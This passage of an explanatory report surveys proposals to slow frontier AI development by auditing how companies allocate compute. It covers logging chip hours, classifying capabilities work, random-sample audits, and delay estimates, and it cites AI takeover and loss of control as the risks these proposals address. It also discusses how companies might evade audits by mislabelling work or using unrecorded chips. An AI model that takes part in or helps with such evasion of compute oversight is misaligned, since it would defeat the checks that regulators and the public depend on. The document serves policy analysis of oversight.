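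That November, two of its researchers, Dean and Larsen, developed the idea in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They propose auditing how each company uses its chips and shifting those chips away from "capabilities" work, meaning anything that makes AI more capable.

The company first logs every hour its chips work. For a research job, the entry records the owner, the type of chip, the time, and the code and data used. It also links to any AI agent that started the job and to any jobs or agents the job started, so an auditor can trace a chain of work even if no person typed a command. For a model answering questions, the entry records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the output will be used in training. It also includes the conversation, unless the company has promised not to keep it.

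The company then converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-hours. AI classifiers and people sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Any job that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. The company also estimates how much of its hardware stood idle.

Next, the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The report also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company classed as non-capabilities work, with bigger projects more likely to be chosen. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the report at first as part of the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then moving it as soon as possible to a place where lying brings real liability, such as the company's financial statements. Finally, an outside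 auditor checks the report.

Their example shows what the second part would change. The 1% in the last column is what remains after subtracting the other shares from 100%.

| Use of the company's compute | No pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
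| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows make up the compute that counts as capabilities work, which falls from 66% to 20%.

Random sampling does more than one might expect. If a company mislabels a fraction $m$ of the compute in its "other research", and the auditor recognises a mislabelled project on reading about it, then a sample of 30 exposes the company with probability

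$$1 - (1 - m)^{30}$$

The chance of catching mislabelled compute in one report is about 96% if a tenth of the compute is mislabelled, and 45% if 2% is. After six reports, or about three months, the chance of catching even the 2% reaches 97%. The main weakness is that mislabelling can be hard to recognise, since a project described as "understanding how models learn" could honestly belong in either category.

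Westover and Sheffield, who worked on defining capabilities work, say that a perfect boundary isn't feasible. The simplest robust rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but that would leave the company no compute for safety research. They prefer a rule that errs towards classifying activities as capabilities work but ignores those that use little compute.

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not be sound enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. With extra measures, they think an auditor could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, the error for a company with a million H100s would be 60,000 chips, which at the speed Meta achieved would perform $10^{26}$ FLOP in about seven weeks. They worry most about companies using compute outside their own records and misclassifying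 capabilities work. Staff could do either without lying outright, so Dean and Larsen want companies to state explicitly that they do neither.

Even honest compliance buys a limited delay. If a company's total compute grows by a factor of $G$ each year, cutting the capabilities share from $c_0$ to $c_1$ sets its research compute back by

$$\text{delay} = \frac{\ln(c_0/c_1)}{\ln G}$$

Cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 20% causes a delay of about 13 months if compute triples each year and nine months if it grows fivefold. After that, research compute grows as fast as before, or it might grow faster, since a company that sells more to customers can buy more chips. With a 15% cap, the formula gives 11 to 16 months. Larsen and Dean (2026) similarly estimate, in the blog version of their plan, that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves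 itself faster and faster, by about a year. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put stronger measures in place.

The delay also comes at the wrong time. The AI Futures Project had noted in August that a fixed share slows companies most while their models are still relatively weak, whereas extra time would be worth more later, when more capable models could help with safety work. Ideally, the group would have outside assessors estimate each company's risk and require the company to stay under a limit. Its illustrative limit was about a 1% chance per month of permanently losing control to AI, which it admitted was enormously high. A risk limit would address the danger directly, but it needs assessors everyone trusts, and a government could misuse it to punish a company it disliked. That would be much harder with a compute share that is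 the same for everyone. The Institute for Progress would not limit anything yet. It wants the government to decide in advance which automated research would be too risky, and to push companies to move resources elsewhere only if they cross that threshold.

All these schemes need some record of what the chips are doing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, argues that even a rule that never mentions compute, such as a delay before a company uses a new model internally, fails if the company can break it on chips that nobody watches. The United Nations (2025) had already listed the amount and allocation of compute among the few things that inspectors could verify now or soon. Much of the remedy for the weaknesses of compute-based rules has turned out to be a more detailed count of compute, sorted by purpose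 across a whole company. The forecasters' influence is easier to see here than in any of the FLOP thresholds, because Kokotajlo's group used its own forecasting model to estimate what the limits would do.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a cruder way to get the same information. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading companies, with access to the buildings and permission to read internal messages, code and records of chip use. They might notice a mislabelled project that a classifier would miss, but they would also see many of the other country's trade secrets.

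Without such a deal, an American limit would bind only American companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this would shrink the American lead less than people assume. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods as they appear. Slower American progress would leave them less to copy, so limits on research compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. A company that slowed down alone could not count on that protection, because its American rivals are much closer behind. According to Fortune, this is why the laboratories' employees and outside experts wanted the government to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.
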